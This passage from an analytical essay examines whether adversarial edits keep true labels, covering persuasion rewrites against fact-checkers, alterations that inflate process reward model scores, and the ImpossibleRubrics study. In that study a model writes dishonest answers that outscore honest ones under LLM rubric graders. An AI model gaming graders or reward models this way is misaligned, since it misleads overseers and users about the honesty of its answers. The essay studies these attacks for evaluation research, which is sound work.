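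They added a second goal to the search, to favor triggers that keep the claim's meaning similar according to an automatic score. The table gives the model's F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) on supported claims, averaged over the ten best triggers for turning "supported" into "refuted".

| Trigger | F1 on supported claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.938 |
| Chosen only to fool the model | 0.060 |
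| Chosen also for similarity | 0.702 |

Most of the damage disappeared. Negations nearly disappeared from the leading triggers too, but "never" remained, and it still cut F1 to 0.048.

They then trained GPT-2 to write a new claim from a piece of evidence and a list of triggers. A separate model discarded claims that did not seem to have the intended verdict. Two people labelled the 312 resulting claims, and an expert decided when they disagreed. The two labellers' agreement on the verdict was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38. The intended verdicts scored an F1 of 58.9 out of 100 against the human labels, while random verdicts would score about 33. One claim meant to be refuted, "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", can hardly be given a verdict.

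The generator therefore prevented only some label changes. With the triggers chosen for similarity, the fact-checker's F1 still fell from its usual 0.866 to 0.635 on the new claims. The researchers appear to have calculated this figure against the human labels, in which case the generator's wrong verdicts do not distort it.

### Keeping the verdict without the meaning

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (January 2026), Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues used a language model to rewrite claims with 23 propaganda techniques from an existing list. These include "flag waving", which appeals to group pride, "whataboutism", which points to wrongdoing elsewhere, and the "conversation killer", a phrase that shuts down discussion. They gave the model, Qwen2.5-7B, the definition of one technique, two examples and the claim, and instructed it to keep the facts identical,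 add no new ones, write a single sentence and stay within 20% of the original length.

The claims came from FEVER and *FEVEROUS* (2021). FEVEROUS has longer claims, and its evidence includes tables. The researchers kept only claims with a gold label of true or false, which left 14,055 in the test sets.

Leite and colleagues require a rewritten claim to keep the original's verdict but not its meaning, because persuasion works by changing emphasis and focus. A red herring, for example, deliberately brings in an unrelated topic. One of their examples shows how a similarity filter could reject a rewrite that keeps the verdict. The original claim is that Steven Horsford retired as majority leader of the Nevada Senate in 2009 and appointed a senator to run an election effort. The rewrite is the slogan "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" The pair scores only 0.45 on BERTScore,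 an automatic measure of similarity. Yet both versions are false, because according to the evidence Horsford became majority leader in February 2009.

This is the right requirement for a fact-checker, which has to judge the claim it is given. But a rewrite can lose the part that makes a claim false. The slogan leaves out the appointment of a senator, and it would have been true if that had been the only false part. Slogans were on average nine tokens shorter than the original claims, which averaged about 17 tokens, so the model often broke the length limit and must have dropped much of the content. Red herrings were on average ten tokens longer than the originals.

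### Checking 690 rewritten claims

The researchers used no similarity filter, so they needed people to check the verdicts. They drew 30 rewritten claims for each technique, 690 in all, balanced between the two collections and between true and false. A trained annotator saw each rewritten claim with the stored evidence but not the original. The annotator identified the central factual assertion, compared it with the evidence and answered true, false or not enough information. The table compares these answers with the gold labels.

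| Technique | Verdict kept | Reversed | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Obfuscation, flag waving, casting doubt, appeal to values | 93.3% each | 0% | 6.7% |
| Conversation killer | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Slogan, loaded language, appeal to authority, appeal to popularity | 90.0% each | 0% | 10.0% |
| Appeal to hypocrisy, guilt by association, whataboutism | 86.7% each | 3.3% | 10.0% |
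| Red herring | 86.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Name-calling | 83.3% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| *Excluded:* appeal to time | 80.0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| *Excluded:* causal oversimplification | 76.7% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| *Excluded:* false dilemma | 56.7% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| *Excluded:* exaggeration or minimisation | 36.7% | 3.3% | 60.0% |
| *Excluded:* consequential oversimplification | 30.0% | 3.3% | 66.7% |
| *Excluded:* questioning the reputation | 26.7% | 0% | 73.3% |
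| *Excluded:* strawman | 16.7% | 6.7% | 76.7% |
| *Excluded:* appeal to fear | 6.7% | 0% | 93.3% |

The researchers excluded the eight techniques that kept the verdict in 80% of cases or fewer. Strawman rewrites failed because they misrepresent the claim by definition, and appeals to fear failed because they introduce consequences that an encyclopedia article can neither confirm nor refute. Without the exclusion, the 23 techniques together would have kept the verdict in 73% of cases.

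The other fifteen kept the verdict in 406 of 450 cases (90.22%). Another 37 claims became undecidable, and 7 had their verdicts reversed. The paper reports a reversal rate of less than 1.5%, but 7 of 450 is 1.56%.

The rate for each technique is rough because it is based on only 30 claims. A measured rate of 93.3% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 98%. Name-calling was kept and appeal to time was excluded because of a difference of one claim.

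The table also doesn't show how many of the 44 failures the rewriting caused, because the annotators saw no unaltered claims for comparison. When FEVER's creators rechecked 227 of their own examples, they found 91.2% annotated correctly, close to the 90.22% here. But Thorne and colleagues had judged 97% of unaltered FEVER claims correct. The rewriting may have caused almost none of the failures if the first figure is the better guide, or most of them if the second is.

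Only one person judged each claim, so there is also no measure of agreement. Supplying the evidence probably made the judgments more reliable. Among the annotators who built *FEVEROUS*, chance-corrected agreement on verdicts was 0.65, and it rose to 0.92 when they had chosen identical evidence.

### A random technique and the worst one

The researchers tested three models as fact-checkers, each trained on ordinary claims and given the stored evidence. They simulated one attacker that picks a technique at random and another that submits all fifteen versions of a claim to the checker and keeps the one with the highest probability of the wrong verdict. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, with the strongest older attack for comparison.

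| Checker and collection | Unaltered | Synonyms swapped | Random technique | Worst technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3% | 84.5% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 85.7% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVER | 90.3% | 81.5% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 82.1% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral-7B, FEVER | 91.4% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 86.4% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

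These models are small by current standards. A version of Llama-3-8B that worked only from a prompt, without training on the two collections, did about as badly on FEVER, so the training did not cause the weakness.

The errors fall mostly on true claims. For RoBERTa, the next table shows how often a verdict that had been correct became wrong.

| | FEVER, random | FEVER, worst | FEVEROUS, random | FEVEROUS, worst |
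|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted as true | 7.0% | 75.9% | 3.9% | 43.4% |
| True claims rejected as false | 39.2% | 100% | 44.9% | 99.9% |

Logic may explain part of this difference. A false claim stays false when another assertion is added, but a true claim with an unsupported addition is no longer fully supported. Take "Everyone is celebrating Cyprus as a major tourist destination", an invented rewrite of a true claim. The evidence confirms that Cyprus is a major destination but doesn't mention any celebration. An annotator who looks for the central assertion will answer "true". Training on plain claims doesn't teach a checker to ignore the addition, and "false" is a defensible answer when the only options are "true" and "false".

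Whether the rewrite kept its true label depends on the rule for judging it. The annotators' rule is sensible, because a reader who wants to know about Cyprus doesn't care about the celebration. But under a stricter rule that requires evidence for the whole sentence, rejecting many of the true claims would not be an error. The preservation rates aren't reported separately for true and false claims, so we can't tell from them whether the annotators had more trouble with the true ones.

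The verdicts also hold only for someone who has the evidence. One false claim says that the Malaysian plover incubates its eggs for 50 days; the real figure is about 30. The obfuscated version says that "the species" does so for about a month and a half. An annotator with the plover article can see that this is still false, but without the article, nobody can tell which species the sentence is about. The researchers also tested whether search programs could find the right Wikipedia page from the rewritten claim, and obfuscation did by far the most harm. With the standard keyword search BM25, the share of the right pages among the top five results fell by 53 points on FEVER and 56 on FEVEROUS. For a claim like the one about the plover, the search fails because the species' name is missing, not because the search program is flawed.

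### How the search favours invalid texts

The annotators checked a random sample of rewrites, so the 90.22% figure applies to the attacker who picks a rewrite at random. The other attacker picks the rewrite on which the checker does worst, and that rewrite is more likely to be invalid.

Suppose that 9.8% of the rewrites are invalid and that these failures are independent of one another. The probability that a claim with fifteen rewrites has at least one invalid one is

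1 − 0.902¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

For outright reversals, at the paper's rate of 1.5%, it is

1 − 0.985¹⁵ ≈ 0.20

So the attacker could choose an invalid rewrite for about four in five claims, and a reversed one for about one in five.

Even a perfect fact-checker would be marked wrong on every reversed rewrite, and the search would select those rewrites because no valid one produces an error. It would appear to fail on 1.5% of claims against the random attacker and on 20% against the other attacker. Undecidable rewrites raise the apparent failure rate further, since neither of the two permitted outputs is right. If the checker's output on these differed from the gold label half the time, its apparent failure rate in the worst case would rise to about 58%.

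The same thing happens, less extremely, whenever researchers look only at successful attacks. Suppose a checker's output differs from the gold label on 60% of invalid rewrites and 10% of valid ones. With 9.8% of all rewrites invalid, their share among the apparent successes is

(0.098 × 0.60) / (0.098 × 0.60 + 0.902 × 0.10) ≈ 0.39

If a better checker errs on only 2% of the valid rewrites, the share rises to 77%. A validity rate from a random sample therefore becomes less informative about successful attacks as models improve. The effect appeared in Atanasova and colleagues' search for trigger words, where negations were among the words that changed the verdict most reliably, even though the researchers had not asked for them.

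Wrong gold labels go undetected in a similar way. Leite and colleagues print ten examples of false claims that the checker accepted after rewriting. One of them, "Honeymoon is the third major-label record by Lana Del Rey", has the gold label "false". But according to the evidence printed beside it, the album is her fourth studio album and third major-label record, so the claim is true. The checker's first verdict was wrong, and a rewrite that used flag waving changed it to the right one. All fifteen rewrites of this claim start from the wrong label, and the attack on it counts as a success if the checker gives the correct verdict on any one of them.

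### What the random technique shows

The best defence of the study is that persuasion lowers accuracy even without a search. With a randomly chosen technique, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 17.9 points on FEVER and 16.8 on FEVEROUS. Even if every invalid rewrite counted as a new error, that would explain at most 9.8 points of each drop, leaving about 8 points on FEVER and 7 on FEVEROUS. Sampling error means the invalid share could be as high as 13%, but that would still leave about 5 and 4 points. So the checkers do have a weakness, at least under the annotators' rule about the central assertion.

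The assumption of independence is also questionable. A claim with a wrong gold label or poor evidence will tend to fail in all its versions, and such claims may account for many of the 44 failures. The more the failures cluster in the same claims, the fewer claims have an invalid rewrite. With name-calling alone, 5 of 30 claims had an invalid rewrite, so the overall share is unlikely to be much below a sixth, but it could be far below 79%.

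Even if 79% of claims had at least one invalid rewrite, about a fifth would have fifteen valid ones. For practically every true claim that RoBERTa had originally classified correctly, the most damaging technique caused it to misclassify the claim, so the failures on that fifth must be real. This argument is weaker if rewrites of true claims are more likely to be invalid. If all the invalid rewrites came from true claims, nearly 20% of the rewrites of true claims would be invalid, and only about 4% of true claims would have fifteen valid ones.

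For false claims, the rates by technique are further evidence that invalid rewrites were not behind most successes. Name-calling preserved the verdict least often of the fifteen techniques, but it got only 2% of false FEVER claims accepted when the checker had evidence. Obfuscation got 38% accepted and repetition 25%, although they kept the verdict in 93% and 97% of the checked cases. Obfuscation is weaker evidence than repetition, because the researchers cite work showing that human fact-checkers often disagree about vague claims. One successful obfuscation changed the plainly false claim that a film's ending was unrelated to Thanksgiving into the claim that it has "a nuanced disconnect from the holiday season", which a second annotator might well have called undecidable.

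The worst-case figures are thus probably too high, but the size of the error can't be calculated from the published rates. Multiplying the attack's success rate by 90%, as the potency formula would, does not correct them, because the 90% describes unselected rewrites.

### Rechecking the selected rewrites

The researchers do not report a validity rate for the rewrites that the worst-case attacker chose. They could draw 300 of these for one checker, half from true claims and half from false, and have several annotators judge each against the evidence. If 80% were valid, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The attacker's choices depend on the checker, so annotators would need to judge the rewrites chosen for RoBERTa and Mistral separately.

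The annotators should also see unaltered claims, as a control, and randomly chosen rewrites, all mixed in without labels. Comparing the random rewrites with the selected ones would measure the selection effect. If the two groups had nearly the same validity rate, the objection would fail and the collapse in accuracy would be almost entirely real.

If the selected rewrites did worse, discarding them would overcorrect, since the same claim may have a valid rewrite that the checker also gets wrong. Instead, annotators would judge each claim's rewrites from most to least damaging until they found a valid one. The checker would fail on that claim only if its verdict on this rewrite was wrong. Most claims would need only one or two judgements, and the result would measure the checker's accuracy against an attacker who has to keep each claim's true verdict unchanged.

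## Mathematical solutions and rubric-graded answers

The true label should be easiest to preserve in mathematics when only the final answer is graded, because most exercises have one right answer and a program can check whether an edited solution still reaches it. Many systems now also score the working, which is much harder to check automatically.

### Models that score each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions or to reward another model during training. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model on 800,000 human labels of individual steps. They could check final answers automatically but needed people to judge the steps.

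The step scores also have to be combined into one score for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while other researchers take the lowest score or the average. The choice matters if someone adds steps. Suppose a model gives three steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, because the last contains a mistake, and someone adds two harmless restatements that score 0.9 each:

before: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.70

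after: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.78

The average has risen although the mistake is still there. The lowest score would have stayed at 0.3.

### Alterations meant to keep a solution correct

*EST-PRM* tests five process reward models on solutions altered in three ways. It illustrates this with a solution that computes a = 2 × 3 = 6, then b = 5 − 1 = 4, then a + b = 10.

- Added steps repeat what the solution has already established, for example that it has now computed both a and b.
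- Reordering moves steps, for example by computing b before a. A program tracks variables and definitions, and forbids any order in which a step uses a variable before another step defines it.
- Confident phrases such as "Clearly" or "By definition" go in front of the steps.

The researchers had a language model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems and put an error into half of the solutions. A solution's label depended only on its final answer, which a program compared with the stored answer.

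Three graduate researchers in mathematics or language processing then judged 500 altered solutions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82. They did not know the reward models' scores and were not told which alteration each solution contained, but a sentence like "Let me restate what we have so far" makes the alteration obvious.

| Alteration | Final answer kept | Valid reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
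| Added steps | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Reordering | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% |

Reordering failed most often, mainly because the program misidentified which steps depended on which. The paper states that the alterations preserve the final answer by construction, but the experts found a changed answer in 5.9% of the reordered solutions. In about half of the failed reorderings, the final answer was unchanged and only the reasoning became invalid.

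### One solution, two labels

For example, an exercise could be to find the side length x of a square with an area of 4.

| Solution | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| x² = 4. A length is positive. So x = 2. | right | valid |
| x² = 4. So x = 2. A length is positive. | right | has a gap |
| The side is half the area. So x = 2. | right | wrong |

Swapping the last two steps of the valid solution leaves a gap, because x² = 4 also allows x = −2 until the reader knows that x is positive. A program that tracks only variables and definitions could permit the swap, since the sentence about lengths doesn't define anything. A lenient teacher might accept the swapped solution, but not the one that claims the side is half the area. All three solutions pass a check of the final answer.

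*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave each solution one label for its answer and another for its reasoning. On 146 competition problems, language models reached the right answer 117 times, but mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 58 cases. The gap is much wider on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 3.5% of the correctly answered solutions to primary-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad problems. The models in both studies are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

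They also depend on what counts as an error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs its judging model to treat skipped steps as flaws. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count a plausible claim as false merely because its proof is missing. By that rule, 24 of 154 physics solutions with the right answer contained an error.

People agree less about reasoning than about answers. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was right and 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43.4% on which step was the first wrong one. Zheng and colleagues had up to five experts with doctoral-level training judge each solution, and discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts gave the same verdict. Yeadon and colleagues also found that the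 stored answers to 16 of 99 physics questions were wrong or physically impossible.

When steps are added to a solution, the label for its reasoning also depends on the marking rule. *EST-PRM* took 200 of its problems from *PRMBench*, a test for process reward models. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) count redundant steps as errors, although they concede that such steps leave the solution correct. By that standard, a reward model should lower its score for the restatements that *EST-PRM* treats as harmless, and neither standard would justify raising it.

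### Invalid solutions that stayed in

*EST-PRM* kept 4,687 of the 5,000 solutions and attributes the 313 removals to unreadable outputs and expert rejections. But the experts reviewed only 500 altered solutions, and rejected about 27 of them if the 500 were split evenly among the three alterations.

Far more invalid solutions must have remained in the final set. If 11.3% of all reordered solutions were invalid, 5,000 of them would include about 565 invalid ones. Even if all 313 removed solutions were invalid reorderings, about 250 would remain.

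This affects how to read the main result. The researchers measured how far the correlation between each model's scores and the correctness of the final answers fell after each alteration.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Fall, added steps | Fall, reordering | Fall, confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
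| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

(The fifth model, from RLHFlow, started with a correlation of only 0.100, so it had little to lose.)

A good process reward model should lower its score when reordering breaks the reasoning. If the final answer is still right, this lowers the correlation and looks like a fault. Suppose that a model scores the 11.3% of solutions with broken reasoning as it would score solutions with wrong answers, and that the overall spread of scores stays the same. The correlation would then fall by about 11.3% of its original value. For the Qwen model, that is

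0.434 × 0.113 ≈ 0.049

which is more than the observed 0.035. The same calculation gives 0.045 for DeepSeek, nearly its whole fall. These two models may have done nothing wrong when the steps changed places. For Math-Shepherd it explains only 0.043 of 0.152, so most of that fall is probably a real weakness. Added steps broke the reasoning in only 3.6% of cases, too few to explain much of the damage they did.

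A higher score is better evidence of a fault in the scoring model, because breaking the reasoning should never raise the score. Reordering raised Math-Shepherd's score by more than 10% on 32.8% of the solutions, and added steps did the same to the Qwen model's score on 47.6%. The Qwen figure is partly a result of the researchers averaging the step scores. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used the lowest step score for the same model in *Reward Under Attack*, because the model's developers trained it to find the first error. Added steps can't raise the lowest score unless they change how the model scores the original steps.

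Tiwari and colleagues found that harmless edits had almost no effect on scores. They had GPT-4o rephrase steps, lengthen or shorten them, or change the order within a step, and the average score moved by 0.04 or less. These edits were milder than inserting or moving whole steps, and the way they were checked also biased the result towards a small effect. GPT-4o judged whether each edit had kept the logic, and people reviewed a pair of solutions only if the score had moved by more than 0.5. Reviewers could therefore remove faulty edits that had changed the score a lot, but not those that had barely changed it. The *EST-PRM* experts did not know the scores, so they could not introduce this bias.

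### Dishonest answers that satisfy a rubric

Many questions have no final answer that a program can check. For these, developers often have one language model write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and another grade answers by it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether dishonest answers could score well under such rubrics. They built 169 tasks that each require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so answering honestly means pointing this out.

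One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection, and the findings for hospital patients are very uncertain. Yet "0.0%" earned full marks on one criterion of the generated rubric, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An adversarial answer with this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining why no figure was possible scored 36.

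Each task comes with a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it must not claim. The rubric writer and the attacker never see it. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer a* to score as high as possible. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grades it alongside a stored honest answer a₀. Claude Opus 5 then acts as the reference judge and compares a* with the certificate. If J is the grade, the attack succeeds when

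J(a*) ≥ J(a₀) and a* violates the certificate

The new text must itself deserve a bad mark, as with the exam answers designed to be wrong, because there is no original text whose label it could keep. But here the attacker is free to write an honest answer, so the label has to come from a judgement made afterwards.

The results depend almost entirely on that judgement. In the surviving records, the reference judge found violations in 522 of 2,100 attacks, and 514 of those 522 scored at least as high as the honest answer. Rubrics from eleven language models failed on 8% to 26% of a common set of 150 tasks, and any error by the reference judge carries over almost directly into these rates.

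The certificates can also be wrong. In a task on vitamin D and mortality, the answer "No, it does not reduce mortality" passed as honest under an early certificate, although the evidence was insufficient to say yes or no. Qin and colleagues noticed this and tightened the certificate.

### One author and forty answers

To check the reference judge, one of the benchmark's authors rated 40 answers without knowing the judge's verdicts, the certificate's checklist or which answers were attacks. The author and the judge agreed on 38 answers, finding a violation in 13 and none in 25. In the remaining two, one violation was found only by the author and the other only by the judge.

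Cohen's kappa corrects this 95% agreement for chance. The author and the judge each found violations in 14 of the 40 answers, or 35%, so chance agreement would be 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and

κ = (0.95 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.89

Thirteen of the 40 were stored honest answers, and the two agreed on all of them. They agreed on 25 of the 27 attacks, which gives a kappa of about 0.85.

An author is well placed to tell whether the judge applies the benchmark designers' idea of honesty, but is also likely to share any mistake in that idea and may remember the tasks. One rater's labels can't show whether other competent people would agree, or which of the 40 answers they would dispute.

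In a later experiment on 45 of the hardest tasks, with attacks written by GPT-5.5, Qin and colleagues changed only the reference judge.

| Reference judge | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.3% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 75.6% |

Claude Opus 5 passed 30 of these attacks, and GPT-5.6-sol found violations in 19 of the 30. In the earlier check, the author found a violation in only one of the 13 attacks that the judge had passed. This suggests the author would side with the more lenient judge, but the earlier check used different answers, which may have been easier. All three models also read the same certificates, so they could be making the same error even where they agree.

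GPT-5.6-sol also rejected three of the stored honest answers. Qin and colleagues confirmed that these did not meet the written requirements, including one that attributed a figure to the wrong source. They left all three in the benchmark and reported the problem.

### Two ways of checking labels

| | *EST-PRM* | *ImpossibleRubrics* |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | three graduate researchers | one author |
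| Hidden from raters | kind of alteration, model scores | judge's verdicts, type of answer, checklist |
| Sample | 500, spread over three alterations | 40: 14 with violations according to the judge, 26 without |
| Agreement | among raters, alpha 0.82 | between rater and judge, kappa 0.89 |
| Faulty items | removed when found | kept and reported |

The higher figure for *ImpossibleRubrics* does not mean that its labels are more reliable, because alpha here measures agreement between people, while kappa measures agreement between one person and a language model. The samples also had different purposes. The *EST-PRM* sample was used to estimate how often each alteration goes wrong. Qin and colleagues chose answers by the judge's verdict so that they had enough with each verdict to look for both kinds of error, but the 95% agreement may not hold for attacks in general.

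Both studies could get firmer results with little extra work. *EST-PRM* could recalculate its effects on only the 470 or so altered solutions that the experts accepted, using the reasoning label as well as the answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, the three judges disagreed about 21 of the 45 attacks. Several outside raters could label those 21 and some of the undisputed ones in a day or two.

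## Edits that change the true label while the model's answer stays the same

Attacks on text usually look for an edit that changes the model's output but not the right answer. A model can also make the reverse error, when a small edit changes the right answer and the output stays the same. With f for the model and h for the human judge, as before, three conditions then hold:

1. f(x) = h(x). The model handled the original correctly.
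2. h(x') ≠ h(x). The edit changed the true label.
3. f(x') = f(x). The output stayed the same, so it is now wrong.

Changing one word can change a text's true label. "Because ice is less dense than water" explains why ice floats, but the answer becomes wrong when "more" replaces "less". A grading model that relies mainly on the words "dense" and "water" would still mark it correct. In an invented film review, "I would happily watch it again" becomes negative when "never" replaces "happily", and a classifier that still outputs "positive" makes the same error.

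| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| True label stays the same | right | wrong (the usual attack) |
| True label changes | wrong (the reverse error) | right, if there are only two classes |

A program can check whether an edit changes the model's answer, but it usually takes a person to judge whether the edit changes the true label. The same model can make the error of keeping its answer when the true label changes and the error of changing its answer when the label stays the same. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found that small changes to an essay could change a scoring model's result a lot, while large changes in content could leave it almost unchanged.

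### Ignoring every change within a fixed distance

Developers often train image classifiers to give the same output for every image within a fixed distance of a training image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that such training can't prevent both kinds of error, which are changing the answer when the true label stays the same and keeping the answer when the true label changes.

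Let ε* be the size of the smallest edit that changes the true label of x, and suppose some harmless edit is larger than ε*. The developer trains the model to ignore all edits up to size ε.

- If ε is smaller than ε*, the harmless edit lies outside the range, and the model may still get it wrong.
- If ε is larger than ε*, the edit that changes the label lies inside the range, and the model learns to give it the old label.

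The fault lies in the distance measure, which ranks an edit that changes the true label as smaller than one that doesn't. For example, the sentence encoder that Herel and colleagues tested placed "so good" slightly closer to "so bad" than to "so tasty", so any threshold loose enough to allow "so tasty" also allows "so bad".

A distance measure that always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new input by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

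The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 1. A program altered 100 images to resemble other digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The edits succeeded for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a limit of 0.4 doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its true label.

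One classifier was proven to keep its correct output on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof is sound, but the classifier agreed with people on only 63% of the program's images (60% in the paper's introduction) and 12% of the handmade ones. The edits had changed the label of 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that gave every image its old label would get about the same scores. The two scores therefore depend mainly on how many labels the edits changed.

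A more informative comparison includes only the altered images that people gave a new label. On the images made by the program, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, while five classifiers designed to resist small changes agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. These percentages come from a few dozen images, but the ordinary classifier also agreed with people most often under a tighter limit of 0.3, and when the program could change only a few pixels, but by any amount.

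### Synonyms and antonyms

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans looked for the same trade-off in text. They call an adversarial text "fickle" if the model's output changes when it shouldn't, and "obstinate" if the output stays the same when it should change. They made fickle texts by swapping words for synonyms, and obstinate ones by replacing a single word with an antonym.

The main experiments used two tasks. In MNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, it judges whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. BERT correctly labelled two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. When "sameness" replaced "difference" in one of them, BERT still labelled them duplicates, and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

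The researchers then trained models with SAFER, which randomly swaps words for near-synonyms throughout training and keeps the original labels. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The columns headed "balanced" are for the researchers' own method.

| Model and task | Synonyms, ordinary training | Synonyms, SAFER | Synonyms, balanced | Antonyms, ordinary training | Antonyms, SAFER | Antonyms, balanced |
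|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 36.6 | 10.6 | 25.7 | 57.5 | 63.3 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 30.9 | 10.0 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 67.2 | 33.0 |
| BERT, Quora | 21.2 | 4.8 | 15.7 | 44.9 | 50.1 | 16.2 |
| RoBERTa, Quora | 18.9 | 4.9 | 16.9 | 40.5 | 46.1 | 13.0 |

SAFER greatly reduced the errors on synonyms, but errors on antonyms rose by 5 to 11 points.

Balanced training uses both kinds of edit. The model represents each text as a vector, and training adds a cost of

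max(0, d(x, synonym version) + m − d(x, antonym version))

where d is the distance between two vectors and m is a margin, which the researchers set to 1. If the synonym version lies at a distance of 0.1 from the original and the antonym version at 0.3, the cost is 0.1 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.8. Training lowers it by pulling the first closer and pushing the second away. Errors on antonyms fell by 23 to 29 points, and accuracy on ordinary text changed by less than a point. The price is that balanced training protects against synonym swaps much less than SAFER does.

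The trade-off does not appear with every method. The researchers also tried A2T, which trains on texts from an actual attack, and it lowered errors on synonyms in all four cases. Errors on antonyms changed by no more than two points in three cases and fell by almost nine points in the fourth, though A2T seems to have had only one run per case. When the researchers added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found no significant trade-off on MNLI.

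They also assumed that replacing a word with its antonym changes the true label, though they concede that it sometimes doesn't. In their example, one text says that the weather is great and "we should go out and have fun", and the other recommends outdoor activities. The second still follows from the first when "great" is changed to "bad". A model that keeps its output is then right but is scored as fooled.

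The attack searches for a swap that leaves the output unchanged, so it will tend to find these harmless antonyms, much as the search through persuasive rewrites favoured invalid claims. The real error rates are probably lower than those in the table. Some of the apparent gain from balanced training could also come from models learning to react to any antonym, whether or not it changes the true label.

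### Small edits with new labels

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples and relabel the results. The experts were in most cases the people who had built the dataset, and their edits usually changed the right answer. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. One edit changed "once" to "before" in a sentence about an astronaut, which reversed the order of two events.

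The experts produced between 150 and 994 edited examples for each of ten datasets, 5,856 in all. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. The experts didn't see a model's output while they worked, so the sets aren't biased towards mislabelled texts, as a search for model errors is.

Models scored lower on the edited examples in all ten datasets, by 5 to 26 points. For four datasets, members of the research team who had not written the edits also took the test.

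| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM, arguments for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref, who or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES, applying a text to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

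People's scores fell much less than the models' on the edited examples, so greater difficulty or bad labels do not fully explain the models' drop. Quoref is a partial exception, because people's scores fell by 6.8 points there and the model's by 15.1.

Some of the lost points are not reverse errors, because some edits left the correct answer unchanged and others added a step of reasoning. The IMDb figures are easier to interpret because each review has one edited version with the opposite label. A model that gets only one of the two right has therefore given both the same output. BERT got both right in 77.8% of pairs. In about 16%, it made the reverse error, getting the original right and the edited version wrong.

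Experts' time is expensive, and a language model can write such edits faster. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini to produce 3,000 edits, and people checked 10% of them. Any unchecked edit that failed to change the true label would have entered the collection with the wrong label.

Pairs like these can also serve as training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 film reviews without making unnecessary changes. The researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2%. They then trained BERT on about 3,400 reviews, either all originals or half originals and half rewrites.

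| Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
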